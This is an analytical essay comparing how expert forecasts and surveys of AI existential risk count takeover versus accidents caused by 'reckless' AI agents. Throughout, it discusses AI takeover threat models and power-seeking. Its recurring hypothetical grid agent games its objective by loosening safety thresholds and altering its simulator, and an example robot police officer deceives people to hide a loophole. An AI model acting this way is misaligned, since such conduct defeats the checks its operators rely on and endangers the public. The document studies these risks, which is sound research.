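Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, explained what his estimates cover more fully than most forecasters. In 2023 he published a set of best guesses for different bad outcomes, because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. If Anyone Builds It quotes two of them. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period.

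His 22% figure for takeover isn't either. It consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build later. By takeover he means that the world is governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. This is a little wider than takeover through power-seeking, since people might simply hand power to such systems. But the definition excludes a catastrophe caused by a reckless agent that governs nothing.

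His figures fit together as follows. The second row is what remains after subtracting takeovers that kill most people from all takeovers.

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability | Causes he names |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% | AI systems govern the world |
| Takeover, and most humans survive the ten years | 11% | AI systems govern the world |
| No takeover, and most humans die | 9% | More destructive war, terrorism |
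| No takeover, but humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | Driving ourselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments |
| Any irreversible damage to the future | 46% | |

The non-takeover part is therefore 24 percentage points, slightly more than the takeover part. Christiano does not name reckless agents among its causes. His examples are all things that people do to one another or to themselves, with AI speeding up the technology or the pace of change. But they are only examples, and his categories leave room for other causes. If a reckless agent released a pathogen that killed most people, the deaths would fall under the 9%. A collapse that left most people alive but with no way to recover would fall under the 15%. His totals can thus include accidents, but his list doesn't indicate how much they contribute.

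The 9% includes deaths that follow directly from building AI and deaths from whatever else goes wrong during the rapid change soon afterwards. He wouldn't describe the second group as deaths "from AI". He treated the death of most humans and the extinction of humanity as roughly equally likely in this category, and admitted that this was imprecise.

Christiano's view of the world's resilience gives some reason to think the 46% includes few accidents. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that lack a feedback loop to keep things on track. An accident such as a grid failure gives very obvious feedback. But he warned readers not to rely on any of the numbers, saying they had about half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He added that only the 15% had much to do with his work.

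His recent public statements are mostly about people losing control of AI. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios quoted him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Neither statement includes a new percentage or mentions other causes.

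### What events do the public figures name?

Most public figures have no breakdown of this kind. The table gives the event as each forecaster, or the press report, worded it.

| Forecaster | Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | AI kills all humans |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans, or wipes them out, depending on the report |
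| Emad Mostaque | 2024 | 50% | Systems more capable than humans wipe everyone out |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2023 | About 20% | Krakovna herself dies from AI before 2100 |

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was the clearest about which event he was forecasting. It would include any accident that killed everyone, but not one that killed a billion people. Axios reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, so he probably had takeover in mind. Shendruk quotes his words exactly but then restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

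Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his 25% figure after an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In a post about the exchange that Windows Central reproduced, the interviewer asks how likely it is that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* calls it a "society-ending disaster". Amodei said that he hated the term p(doom), and that there was a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. A blackout that killed a million people, after which the world recovered and prospered, could count towards either figure.

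He had earlier told Fortune (2023) that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that "this will go wrong". The wording does not show whether he became more worried over the next two years or was describing a different event.

Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% cover different outcomes, so they don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic. Someone who put extinction at 10% and a permanent AI-backed dictatorship at 15% could sincerely give 10% for extinction alone and 25% for either outcome. Christiano's guess is 20%, 22% or 46% depending on which outcome the question names, so the choice of outcome can more than double the figure.

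Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10–20% several times, and journalists have described it as the chance of different events. TechSpot reported it as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, Storyboard18 as the chance of AI taking over the world, and Fortune as the chance of AI wiping out humans after superintelligence is developed. The first two descriptions exclude accidents, however deadly, while the third includes an accident that kills everyone. Hinton's own explanation suggests he means takeover. According to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*, he argued that powerful AI will inevitably develop goals such as survival and control. His number has also varied, and in 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%.

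The older statements collected by If Anyone Builds It are no easier to compare. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave neither a cause nor a threshold for "catastrophic", so his figure could include accidents that fall well short of extinction. Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was answering a question about her own death, which a local accident or an attack by one person using AI could also cause. Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, came closest to the grid example, because he expected the systems to be running "all our critical infrastructure". But he didn't say whether they would wipe people out to gain control or in the course of doing something else.

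Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who find the question of AI existential risk too complicated "just make up a number", and Shendruk argues that no data support the estimates. Axios, more sympathetically, says that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, the forecaster may never have added up separate scenarios, and there may be no answer to how much of the 10% comes from accidents.

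## What do surveys that ask only about the outcome count?

Surveys that ask only about the outcome count an accident only if it is bad enough. In the best-known surveys, a reckless AI agent that killed everyone would count, but one that killed a hundred million people usually would not. It is easier to check what survey answers cover than what a number from an interview covers, because respondents all answer the same written question.

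### Four wordings from AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run the most widely quoted series of these surveys. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. A journal published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

Respondents considered very bad outcomes twice. Everyone first assessed the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause they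 named and whether they set a deadline. The medians, means and sample sizes below are from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Version | What causes the outcome | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
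| Century | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |
| Impact | High-level machine intelligence, with an "extremely bad" result | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |

The general version covers any mechanism. It would count human extinction caused by a reckless agent or by a terrorist using AI. An accident that left survivors would count only if it left humanity permanently and severely disempowered, for example through a collapse with no recovery. If the grid agent caused a blackout that killed a hundred million people and the rest rebuilt, it would not count. The disempowerment wording matters much more for takeover, which qualifies even if nobody dies. The century version is the same, except that the catastrophe must happen within a hundred years.

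The control version is harder to apply. The utility's engineers could switch off the grid agent once the blackout began, but that might be too late to prevent the damage. One respondent might call this an inability to control the system, while another might use the phrase only for systems that resist. If the accident killed everyone, only the first respondent would count it.

In the impact version, extinction is only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent could also include a billion deaths. But the question was about the long run, so if the world later recovered and prospered, that future would probably belong under one of the better outcomes. The harm also has to come from high-level machine intelligence, which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. A much less capable agent could wreck a power grid before then, and that harm would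 not count.

### The narrower question got the higher answer

If people go extinct because they can't control AI systems, then AI advances caused their extinction. The control version therefore covers a subset of the outcomes in the general version, so its probability can't be higher. Yet its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Different people answered the two versions, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the means is more than twice its standard error. The 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version.

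The wording probably made respondents think of a particular story. "Future AI advances" could mean almost anything, whereas "human inability to control" suggests how the disaster would happen. People often find a specific story more plausible than a general category.

The risk from accidents can't be estimated by subtracting the answers to the question about loss of control from the answers to the general question. The difference should be the risk that doesn't come from loss of control, including misuse and perhaps most accidents, but it is minus five percentage points using the medians and about minus three using the means.

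Respondents were also inconsistent about automation. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but for every occupation the equivalent date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say the two events are so similar that the gap may be a framing effect. They also cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The group that gave the much lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

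In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts doubts that its respondents had this problem. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. These points reasonably support reading the 5% as a sign of real concern, but the figure still isn't precise enough to reveal a small contribution from accidents.

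Answers can also change when the wording stays the same. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the general question to people at a Harvard book talk, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. At the talk, Soares argued that superhuman AI threatens everyone with extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by about 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. These people chose to attend, so their high estimates are weak evidence of what anyone else believes. But the change over a single evening suggests that answers to an outcome question depend partly on which scenarios people have recently heard about.

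### What were the researchers picturing?

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey raised human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A question that names no mechanism can establish whether they are concerned, but not what they are concerned about.

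Grace acknowledges part of this problem in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave to extinction and how much to disempowerment or other very bad outcomes. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. She adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "permanent and severe human disempowerment". The distinction matters for accidents, which could plausibly cause extinction but could hardly disempower humanity without first killing a great many people. If most of the 5% is for outcomes in which people lose power but survive, accidents can't account for much of it.

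Two other parts of the survey come closer to distinguishing accidents from takeover. In one, between 649 and 667 respondents judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, as the grid agent does when it loosens the safety thresholds. "Take actions to attain power" ranked last and was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. These researchers therefore expected the behaviour behind accidents more confidently than the behaviour behind takeover. However, unexpected methods are often harmless or even welcome, and the answers don't measure the probability of disaster from either trait.

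In the other part, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. Two of the scenarios involve misalignment. In one, a powerful AI system "has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power, and people end up with less say in decisions. In a chart ordered from most to least extreme concern, the catastrophe is seventh and the loss of human influence is tenth.

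The catastrophe scenario doesn't exclude power-seeking, and a reduced role for humans is much milder than losing control for good, so these ratings don't show that AI researchers worry more about accidents than about takeover. Grace and colleagues also point out that a respondent might rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 figures remain the latest it has published. In October 2025 Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

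### A question that covers all misalignment

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or had recently left OpenAI, and 44 of them replied.

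Both questions were about the chance that the future turns out drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. In the other, the cause was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

The wording about deployers' intentions covers all reckless agents because it doesn't mention power. The grid agent counts because the utility that deployed it wanted fewer outages and got a dangerous grid, whether or not the agent sought influence or would have resisted being switched off. Carlsmith's premises exclude such agents at the third or fourth step, but Bensinger's question has no equivalent steps. The wording leaves out most misuse, since an AI system that helps a terrorist is doing what its deployer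 wanted.

This question therefore comes closest of all the outcome questions to the denominator of the accident share, which is the probability of accidents plus takeover. The fit isn't exact, because a plain malfunction also frustrates the people who deployed the system. One respondent who answered 50% noticed an even wider reading, in which people might never build AI advanced enough to give them the future they wanted, and AI systems would in a sense have failed to do what anyone wanted. On a narrower reading, this respondent's answer was about 15%.

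The severity threshold is still high. "Drastically less" refers to the value of the entire future, which a blackout would barely reduce if civilisation fully recovered. It is less clear how large the loss must be. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of humanity's potential would be enough, but Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires losing most of it. Some accidents might meet Bensinger's threshold but not Ord's, for instance if the survivors rebuilt a permanently poorer society.

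The answers also depended heavily on who replied. The median was 70% among MIRI's staff and 26% among people who named another employer. Bensinger warned that knowing his views might have influenced respondents. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses the comparison of scenarios in another survey, which covered a similar group in the same period. That survey's median for AI existential catastrophe was only 10%, even though its definition also included misuse. Bensinger suggested that its answer format partly explained the low figure, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

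Subtracting an estimate of takeover from Bensinger's 30% does not reliably isolate accidents. Subtracting Christiano's 22%, for example, leaves eight percentage points, but the two figures come from different people with different thresholds, and this group's opinions varied by far more than eight points.

### Counting deaths instead of disempowerment

The Forecasting Research Institute took another approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them after discussion, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other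 participants would forecast.

In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
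| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both of the tournament's definitions depend only on how many people die. They include deadly accidents but exclude a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition and would count in the general AI Impacts question. Accidents should therefore make up a larger share of the tournament's risk estimates than of a forecast that includes disempowerment.

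The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as likely as AI extinction, and the experts thought it was about four times as likely. Most of the probability they gave to catastrophe was therefore for disasters that kill at least 800 million people but stop short of extinction. A very severe accident seems most plausible in this range, although misuse and failed takeovers belong there too. The threshold of 800 million deaths is still extremely high. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of expert opinion, counts a million deaths as catastrophic.

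In their written arguments, the teams considered more than takeover. Some forecasters thought AI systems might use up resources that people need to survive, or make the Earth uninhabitable by optimising it for themselves, perhaps by lowering the temperature. People would then die as a side effect, but whether that is an accident depends on how the system gained so much influence over the planet. Others argued that AI would have no ill intent, which is a reason to doubt that it would set out to kill people, but not that it could kill them through recklessness.

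Another of their arguments does give a reason to doubt that an accident would kill everyone. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little incentive to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them. A system that had seized power might at least have reason to stop the survivors from interfering, but a reckless agent would have no such reason to pursue them.

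It is also hard to decide which deaths AI caused, as it is with Ord's table of risks. The superforecasters separately gave a 0.8% chance that engineered pathogens would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. A forecaster who counted a reckless AI agent's pathogen under engineered pathogens would leave a major type of accident out of the AI figure.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. Hadshar treats this as more than a fourfold rise in AI risk. But the follow-up question was about extinction in general, so the 1% could also include extinction from a natural pandemic or an asteroid.

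### Do concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about the same thing?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters in the tournament materially changed the other side's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments. Their forecasting records so far don't show which group is right. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

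The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end of the project, the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were still about 20 percentage points apart, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Resolving one of the most important short-term questions the project identified should narrow that gap by only about one point.

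The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. Their median forecasts that AI would cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being were 30% and 40%, respectively. An accident that greatly reduced the population would count even if people eventually recovered. The sceptics may therefore have been more open to slower or less complete disasters than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. However, the broader question changed both the time limit and the outcome, so it is unclear which change brought the groups closer.

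The institute also had trouble defining existential catastrophe. It had wanted a definition close to Ord's, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. One critic pointed out that a permanent totalitarian regime, for example, need not cause an economic collapse or leave a tiny population. An existential accident would almost certainly do one or the other. Criteria based on economic collapse and population therefore fit accidents better than they fit some of the outcomes people fear from AI, including a takeover in which people survive.

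### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's most relevant recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey wave from May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI" and used the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The questions assumed either slow progress by 2030, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

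| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some who gave AI a larger share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every way a catastrophe could happen that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI threats as substantial risks. They disagree partly about what AI would have to do to count as the cause.

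The same wave included a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation.

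The grid agent's blackout would fit the infrastructure category well, and these forecasters considered that category one of the most likely sources of harm. But a plain malfunction would fit it too, because the category describes where the error happens rather than why the AI system made it. The threshold is also low enough that harm from a single badly managed chemical plant could meet it.

Small accidents can be likely even if enormous ones are not. Some panel members expected warning events to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a blackout that killed a few thousand people might lead governments to restrict the agents that could otherwise have caused a far worse disaster.

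## What do surveys that ask about the cause find?

Human specialists who have answered such questions spread their probability widely across causes, while language models overwhelmingly name loss of control. None of the surveys offers the reckless agent as an option, so respondents who expected accidents had to count them under another one. Such surveys are rare. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, lists the lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible as one of the gaps in earlier work.

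### Where would a reckless agent fit?

The most detailed question about causes went to people who work on AI safety and governance. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers at organisations such as MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and give the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for anything else. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions and published a short version of the results in 2021.

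| Scenario | What happens | Does a reckless agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of world domination, and the future contains very little that people value | Only on a loose reading of "hostile" |
| Influence-seeking | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and people go extinct or lose all influence for good | No |
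| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Its goal fits, but the outcome may not |
| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions are the immediate cause of the catastrophe | Only if it provokes people into fighting |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, other than in such a war | No |
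| Other | Anything else | Yes |

A reckless agent is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them. Some respondents might call any goal hostile if pursuing it kills everyone, but the survey referred them to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which would have made most of them think of a takeover.

The influence-seeking scenario comes from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. The word "accidentally" in the scenario refers to how the systems are trained. Developers didn't mean to build systems that seek influence, but the systems do seek it, so the scenario is a takeover.

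The easy-to-measure scenario, from the same essay, is the hardest to classify. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a robot police officer ordered to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes it hard to report crimes, then deceives people to keep the loophole open. The grid agent does much the same by loosening the safety thresholds and altering the simulator. But in the scenario people lose influence gradually as such systems take over more of society, whereas the grid agent causes a sudden blackout. If civilisation never recovered, the survivors would also have lost influence over the future, so a respondent could have counted the blackout under this scenario. A respondent who pictured a slow decline would have put it under "other".

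Some accidents would count as war under the survey's definition. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, builds on the survey. It describes a scenario in which a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and raises a false alarm. NATO strikes first, and the conflict escalates to nuclear weapons. People start this war deliberately, so it meets the definition. The same would be true if a reckless agent had raised the alarm to improve its score for detecting threats.

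### How the respondents divided the probability

Respondents did not rate any one scenario as clearly the most likely. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other", while the means were 15% to 18% and 25% respectively. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had expected practical dangers such as war and misuse to rank above a sudden superintelligence, and was surprised that they didn't. Respondents were slightly more worried about the dangers closest to their own work, which were war and misuse for policy researchers and flawed optimisation for technical researchers.

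Individuals disagreed far more than the similar medians suggest. About 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points away from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer, the average distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die).

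Readers can't combine the scenarios by adding their medians. The three scenarios that involve misaligned AI systems had a combined median of 50%, but their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. Martin also adds medians to put war, misuse and "other" at around 40%, which is too low for the same reason. If each person's answers summed to 100%, the median total for war, misuse and "other" was also 50%.

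That 50% for misaligned systems includes the easy-to-measure scenario, in which people can lose influence even if no system tries to take it from them, so it isn't a figure for takeover alone. The survey also gave every respondent equal weight, so the 50% doesn't show how a pooled forecast would divide the risk. Respondents' estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 1% and gives "other" 60% of it, while a second puts the chance at 50% and gives "other" 10% of it. Their average answer for "other" is 35%. If they averaged their forecasts before dividing up the risk, "other" would make up only 11% of it, because nearly all the risk comes from the second researcher. The published results don't show whether the people who favoured "other" were more or less worried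 than average.

About 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to expect a different disaster first.

### What did people mean by "other"?

Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of these scenarios had never appeared in public. Martin had transcripts of all the comments, though he misdates the survey to 2019. He reports several themes:

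- automation of critical infrastructure, which makes society fragile and leads to systemic crises
- failures in the interaction between automated systems
- AI systems that optimise the goals people specified, seem aligned on the surface and cause harm nobody anticipated
- a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities
- control by AI without human oversight, much like a bureaucracy

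The third theme almost defines a reckless agent. The grid agent would fit both it and the first theme. But infrastructure can become fragile without any misaligned agent, and the last two themes describe slow changes rather than disasters. Martin also mentions "other" scenarios in which AI makes the world too stable, locked into a very poor state. He doesn't say how many people raised each theme, so we can't tell how much of the 20% was for accidents. The total for accidents could also be more than 20%, since respondents could have counted some of them under war or easy-to-measure goals.

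"Other" may also contain catastrophes that AI did nothing to cause. The survey counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, had anyone built it in time. One of the survey's authors confirmed that this was intentional, but guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of such cases. At least one respondent had, and remembered being unsure whether to count them.

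Martin then rated his own versions of the scenarios that don't involve takeover, but his terms are easy to misread. He contrasts "misuse risks" with "accident risks", and his example of an accident risk is takeover by a power-seeking AI system. He also leaves out harmful actions that AI systems take autonomously, so the grid agent has no clear place in his report.

The closest scenario to it is one Martin calls "Misaligned Metrics". Companies rush unreliable AI into finance, medicine and public administration, where it causes harm through factual errors, poor testing and badly chosen measures of success. Martin notes that this requires no power-seeking, strategic awareness or advanced planning. He rates its plausibility at 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for an influence-seeking takeover, but its severity at only 2, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. The scores are rankings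 based on intuition, not probabilities. Still, they suggest why a survey that starts by assuming an existential catastrophe might find few accidents, since that assumption excludes failures that are common but survivable.

Others go further and doubt that an accident could cause extinction. Analysts writing in Scientific American examined ways AI could wipe out humanity, including secretly producing a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. They concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that an AI system would need to adopt extinction as an objective. The gas example is convincing, since a reckless agent would have little reason to hide its factories from international inspectors. But the conclusion may not hold for every route to extinction, and the 2020 survey also counted collapses and stagnant futures in which people survive.

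Clarke and colleagues warn that their scenarios are not fully mutually exclusive, and say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. Some definitions address overlap explicitly. Misuse excludes war, for example, and the easy-to-measure scenario excludes cases in which either of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurs. But a terrorist could deliberately release an influence-seeking system, and two respondents who expected this might choose different categories. Clarke and colleagues recommend treating the results only as an indication of what people find plausible.

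Clarke's later classification, *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, has no category for reckless agents either. The only misaligned AI it lists as a source of existential risk is power-seeking AI. A commenter approved of leaving out "misaligned, non-power-seeking AI" and called it a fairly common misinterpretation of some concerns about AI. Some people who worry about accidents may have misunderstood an argument about takeover, but the comments in the survey suggest that several specialists had non-power-seeking failures in mind and knew that they were different from takeover.

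### Organizational failure or rogue AI?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of risk into four. Malicious use is the intentional cause. The AI race is the structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. Organizational risks are the accidental cause. Rogue AIs, which are hard to control because they are far more intelligent than people, are what the paper calls the internal cause.

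The section on organizational risks discusses accidents in the everyday sense, including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility, which killed at least 66 people after poor maintenance and a procedural error. These disasters involved no malice and little competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts.

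Their AI example is a mistake at OpenAI, where researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying up the code. The model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and training continued overnight before anyone stopped it. A human slip had produced a system with dispositions that nobody wanted. The same slip could make a much more capable agent misaligned and dangerous, and the resulting disaster would still belong under organizational risks.

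Most reckless agents, however, would count as rogue AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues begin that section's list of mechanisms with proxy gaming, in which a system finds a loophole in the measurable goal it was given. In their example, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more by circling three targets than by finishing the race, while repeatedly crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire. In the worst case they imagine, a very powerful agent optimises a flawed objective "to an extreme degree without regard for human life", which would make it reckless even if it did not seek power.

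The same section then covers goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Hendrycks and colleagues say their discussion of power-seeking relies heavily on Carlsmith. The rogue AI category therefore includes both accidents and takeovers, which the accident share is meant to separate.

The AI race category also includes accidents, such as a mistake in automated warfare that can escalate before people have time to intervene. The four categories describe different stages of a disaster, so a single disaster can belong to several of them. Suppose a utility rushes to install the grid agent because its competitors already have one. Its managers ignore an engineer's warning about the safety thresholds, and the agent then loosens the thresholds to improve its score. The race, the organizational failure and the rogue AI all helped cause the resulting blackout.

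Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the causes interact, and give the example of a race that leads a company to neglect security, so that criminals obtain its model. This overlap does no harm to their aim of identifying points where people could intervene, but it becomes a problem when survey respondents must choose only one category. Other schemes wouldn't necessarily do better. Chin, who reviewed them, calls the choice of categories fairly subjective and cites one scheme that groups accidents with misuse and separates both from misaligned goals.

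### What language models answered

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model the general version of the AI Impacts question, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation, and had to choose exactly one of the four causes as the most likely primary cause. Kauk randomised the order of the causes and ran each query five times.

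At default settings, the models' median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question were five times as spread out. The models' answers about the cause varied even less than their probabilities.

| Cause | Share of models' answers | An accident it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 88% | A system far more intelligent than people games a flawed objective |
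| AI race | 10% | A hastily deployed military system makes a mistake that escalates |
| Organizational failures | 1% | A developer with a poor safety culture loses control of an experiment |
| Malicious use | 0% | Hardly any |

Accidents may account for more than the 1% in the third row. Kauk's prompt used the phrase "catastrophic accidents" only in that category, but it also listed proxy gaming as an example of rogue AI, next to power-seeking and deception. A model that predicted the grid agent would end civilisation could therefore reasonably have chosen rogue AI, the same answer as a model that predicted a takeover. The 88% for rogue AI could in principle consist entirely of takeovers or include a great many accidents.

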